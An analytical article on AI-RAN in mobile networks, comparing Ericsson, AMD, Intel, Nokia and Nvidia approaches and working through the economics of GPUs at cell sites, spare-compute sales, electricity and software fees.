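#### Ericsson and custom chips

Ericsson argues that the AI models useful in a radio network are small. Its main example is link adaptation, which sets, for each phone, how many bits to pack into each symbol and how much redundancy to add. If these settings are too conservative, the cell wastes spectrum, and if they are too aggressive, blocks arrive damaged and the network must resend them. Gabriel Foglander, Ericsson's head of RAN strategy, has described running an AI model for this on custom silicon in less than 40 microseconds.

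A rough calculation with invented model sizes shows why the choice of task matters. Suppose that a link adaptation model needs 100,000 multiply-adds for each decision, and that the cell makes 16 decisions per slot. The total is 1.6 million multiply-adds per slot, or a rate of 40 billion a second if they must finish within 40 microseconds, which is modest for a modern chip. A neural receiver has to process all 45,864 positions in a 100 MHz slot. If it needs 10,000 multiply-adds for each position, the total is about 459 million per slot, nearly 300 times as many. This suggests that Ericsson can be right about link adaptation while Nokia is right that some other features need a much larger processor. Their disagreement is then about how much a neural receiver adds once the simpler features are in place, which the autumn trials did not measure.

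VodafoneThree has also deployed Ericsson massive MIMO radios with built-in AI accelerators in London, so it will be able to compare both vendors' approaches within one national network. Different sites and frequency bands would complicate the comparison.

Ericsson also worries about dependence on CUDA. Michael Begley said the company was trying hard to keep its software portable, according to IEEE Techblog's *Orange, Nokia, Nvidia, and Intel debate*. Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, told investors in July that the company's software could run on Intel-type processors, GPUs or Ericsson's own silicon. That flexibility is probably greatest above Layer 1.

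#### AMD, Intel and ordinary processors

AMD argues that operators don't need a special accelerator. Piotr Weglicki, who leads its telecom business, predicted "a big, big backlash" against power-hungry data-centre GPUs in mobile networks. Operators disliked the power use of AMD's separate accelerator card, so the company now offers processors with up to 84 cores that run error correction in software. Samsung has tested this with several cells.

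If a site needs fewer general-purpose cores for radio work at night, the operator can use the spare ones for an AI model or another application, so no circuit sits idle. But a general-purpose core normally uses more energy than a dedicated circuit for the same error correction. Weglicki responds that each generation of processors does more within the same power limit.

Intel's Xeon 6 has up to 72 cores and instructions for running AI models. Its built-in error-correction circuit should use less power than doing the same work in software. Intel's rivals object that baseband software written for this circuit is harder to move to other processors. This lock-in argument is weaker against Intel than against Nvidia because only part of the software depends on the circuit.

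AMD's and Intel's arguments need the same test as Nokia's. Neither company's processor has a published result from these trials that shows spectral efficiency, power and the number of cells together. But they have a practical advantage, because virtualised networks on Intel processors already serve customers at tens of thousands of sites.

#### Nokia's and Nvidia's replies

Nokia says its GPU products will work within "broadly similar" power limits to existing equipment and carry more data, so each bit will take less energy. This is true only where the extra capacity is used. Suppose a current baseband unit draws 250 watts and its GPU replacement draws 300. The site would have to carry 20% more traffic to keep the energy per bit the same. If traffic doesn't change because the cell wasn't full, the energy per bit rises by 20%.

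Nokia expects the hardware to last far into the 6G era, according to IEEE Techblog's *Nokia’s new AI-RAN platform and Standalone AI-RAN node with Nvidia GPUs* (2026), which quotes Light Reading's interview with the company. A $15,000 unit that lasts ten years costs less per year than a $10,000 unit that lasts six. But Nokia also argues for GPUs because they improve quickly, and the faster they improve, the sooner a 2027 model will seem slow compared with newer ones. An operator can keep old hardware running but may not get the newest features.

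Nvidia's reply is mostly about the economics of chip design. Ronnie Vasishta, who runs its telecom business, has said that "the world is developing on Nvidia", meaning that programmers and research money are moving to its platform while the market for radio chips shrinks. AMD and Intel can make the same argument for CPUs, so it is a stronger argument against custom silicon than for GPUs.

Earl Lum of EJL Wireless Research pointed out that Huawei and ZTE don't put GPUs in their base stations, which he took as a judgement on power use. This is weak evidence, because both vendors have chips of their own and American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's best ones. They might have avoided GPUs even if GPUs were better.

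### Selling spare computing

When SoftBank announced the results of its Fujisawa trial in November 2024, it and Nvidia estimated that an operator could earn about $5 from running AI models for every $1 it invested in AI-RAN equipment. Bruno Zerbib, Orange's chief technology and innovation officer, attacked a higher figure, $18, at OpenTech, the company's annual event in Paris, held on 17–19 November 2026. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog described it as Nvidia's often-cited claim that $1 spent on GPUs in the RAN generates $18 of value for the operator. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since "value" could include savings as well as sales.

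Zerbib objected that somebody has to pay the $18. Customers will buy a new service only if it is worth clearly more to them than its price, and Zerbib assumed it must be worth at least twice as much. Each $1 of equipment would then have to create $36 of value for customers, which Zerbib considered unrealistic at scale.

The table converts these ratios into hourly prices, assuming that a computer costs $10,000 and lasts five years, and that the ratios apply to its whole life. The last column also assumes that the operator can sell its computing only for eight hours a night, when radio traffic is low.

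| Claim | Total over five years | Per hour, if sold around the clock | Per hour, if sold eight hours a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 per $1 | $50,000 | $1.14 | $3.42 |
| $18 per $1 | $180,000 | $4.11 | $12.33 |
| $36 per $1 (value to customers) | $360,000 | $8.22 | $24.66 |

The operator would have to get these prices for whatever computing capacity the radio work leaves free, while competing with data centres, which can sell a whole GPU all day.

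Zerbib's doubling is a rule of thumb and open to question, since a company might pay $1 for computing that saves it $1.20. If part of the $18 is the operator's own savings, no customer has to pay for that part. Competition seems a more serious problem than the $36. If $1 of equipment earned $18, cloud companies would install more of it and cut their prices until the return was ordinary. An operator could keep a high return only by selling something cloud companies can't offer, such as a response within a few milliseconds, and the market for that is much smaller than the market for AI computing in general. Nandlall likewise said the case for accelerated platforms depends on paid use, falling prices for running AI models and how long the hardware remains competitive.

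The consulting firm STL Partners (2025) produced a far more cautious estimate, modelling a medium-sized operator with 15,000 cell sites and $7.5 billion of annual revenue. *Quantifying the revenue and cost benefits from implementing AI-RAN* concluded that improving the radio network alone was unlikely to justify the full investment. Letting other companies run AI work on the equipment would add $359 million a year by the tenth year, or about 4.8% of revenue.

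That is about $23,900 per site, and only in the tenth year. High-end Nvidia systems can cost more than $125,000 each, according to STL Partners' *AI-RAN architecture*. Putting one at all 15,000 sites would cost about $1.9 billion, more than five times that year's additional revenue. An operator would use cheaper computers at most sites or equip only the busiest ones, but it would then have less computing to sell. The model's forecast could be too pessimistic, but it suggests that $18 per $1 is far from an independent estimate.

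Equipment makers disagree about which benefit should pay for AI-RAN. Nokia wants the radio gains to cover the cost. Rob Hughes of 1Finity, Fujitsu's network equipment company, thinks they won't and advises operators to sell spare computing capacity to businesses (de Looper, 2026, *1Finity*). A panel with Deutsche Telekom, the Turkish operator Turkcell and 1Finity found proven value mainly in running the network more efficiently (de Looper, 2026, *AI-RAN payback is real but lives in network operations*). Automating operations doesn't generally require a GPU at each mast.

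### Who has bought computing at radio sites

Paying customers would resolve many of these doubts, but they are hard to find. STL Partners judged in 2025 that demand for AI work on radio equipment was limited, and that operators were wary of mixing it with network functions. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's list of trials includes no outside company that pays for computing at a cell site. The AI work in the T-Mobile and Elisa tests shows that applications can run there, but not that anyone would pay for them.

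Early supporters of AI-RAN have spent cautiously on it. In the spring of 2026, Indonesia's Indosat was still working in a research facility in Surabaya and had no near-term plan to buy GPUs for cell sites until it saw measurable value. SoftBank, which has promoted AI-RAN more than any other operator, had planned only a handful of sites for its next financial year.

Operators are spending more readily on AI factories. Le Maistre reported that Telecom Italia and Fastweb + Vodafone, another Italian operator, were among those with new or larger ones in October. Customers who rent computing there don't need a GPU at a mast. If anything, a successful AI factory makes it harder to sell computing at cell sites, because the operator would be competing with itself.

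Orange expects some future demand for computing near users, from robots and industrial sensors that run AI models. But Zerbib expects cheaper chips from Nvidia's rivals to be good enough for much of this work as freely available AI models improve. An operator could therefore serve these customers from a separate server without changing the baseband. Samsung's Alok Shah has suggested a similar approach for virtualised networks, where an operator can add an off-the-shelf GPU card to the server at sites that need one.

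### Electricity, hardware and fees

Operators often object that GPUs use too much power, and it is worth working out what that costs. A 300-watt computer, about the size of ARC-Pro, running all year at 10,000 sites uses

$$0.3 \text{ kW} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times 10{,}000 \approx 26.3 \text{ million kWh.}$$

At an assumed price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, this costs about $3.9 million a year, or $394 per site. Cooling might add a third. The additional cost is lower because the computer replaces equipment that also uses electricity. If the old unit drew 200 watts, the increase would be $1.3 million a year.

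For an operator the size of STL's example, $3.9 million is about 0.05% of revenue. Over ten years the electricity costs less than $4,000 per site, while the GPU alone might cost $10,000. The electricity bill is therefore a weaker objection to a GPU of this size than people sometimes suggest. Heat and the limits of existing cabinets are stronger objections, since a site without spare power or cooling may need building work before it can take the GPU. These figures don't apply to a large data-centre server with several GPUs, which can draw several kilowatts.

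Prices matter more but remain unclear. Nokia told TelecomTV that hardware should cost about the same as its existing products, and that its software subscriptions would scale with an operator's needs. *Nokia's AI-RAN strategy needs real-world results, transparent TCO and deep vendor partnerships* (Kirby, 2026) argued that most operators would want live data and a clear total cost before being convinced.

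Zerbib warned that operators could pay recurring software fees on top of buying expensive GPUs, because important radio algorithms would be part of Nvidia's software. Zerbib also thought Nvidia might take software revenue from Nokia. That depends on which company writes the valuable algorithms. Nokia says the gains come mainly from its own software. If so, Nokia would collect the subscription and Nvidia would earn money from the GPU. If Nvidia later offered a better receiver of its own, Nokia would have less to sell, and operators might face two fees.

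A subscription can quickly use up the savings from postponing an upgrade. Suppose a capacity gain lets an operator postpone a $50,000 site upgrade, and borrowing costs 8% a year. Each year of delay saves about $4,000. If the subscription for that site costs more than that per year, the operator loses money by waiting, even before paying for the GPU. A larger capacity gain extends the delay but doesn't raise the yearly saving. The subscription is worth more if it lets the operator avoid the upgrade altogether, avoid buying spectrum or sell the additional capacity. It is worth almost nothing at a site that would never have reached capacity.

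Orange is well placed to press these points because it splits its French network between Ericsson and Nokia and can compare their offers. It is testing Nokia's GPU software, including neural receivers, but Zerbib said Orange should avoid "a risky architecture change" that offers no benefit today. It also plans to choose a supplier in early 2027 for a platform that automates its radio network across vendors. The platform will let Orange use AI on its existing equipment, regardless of which chip Nokia puts in its next base station.
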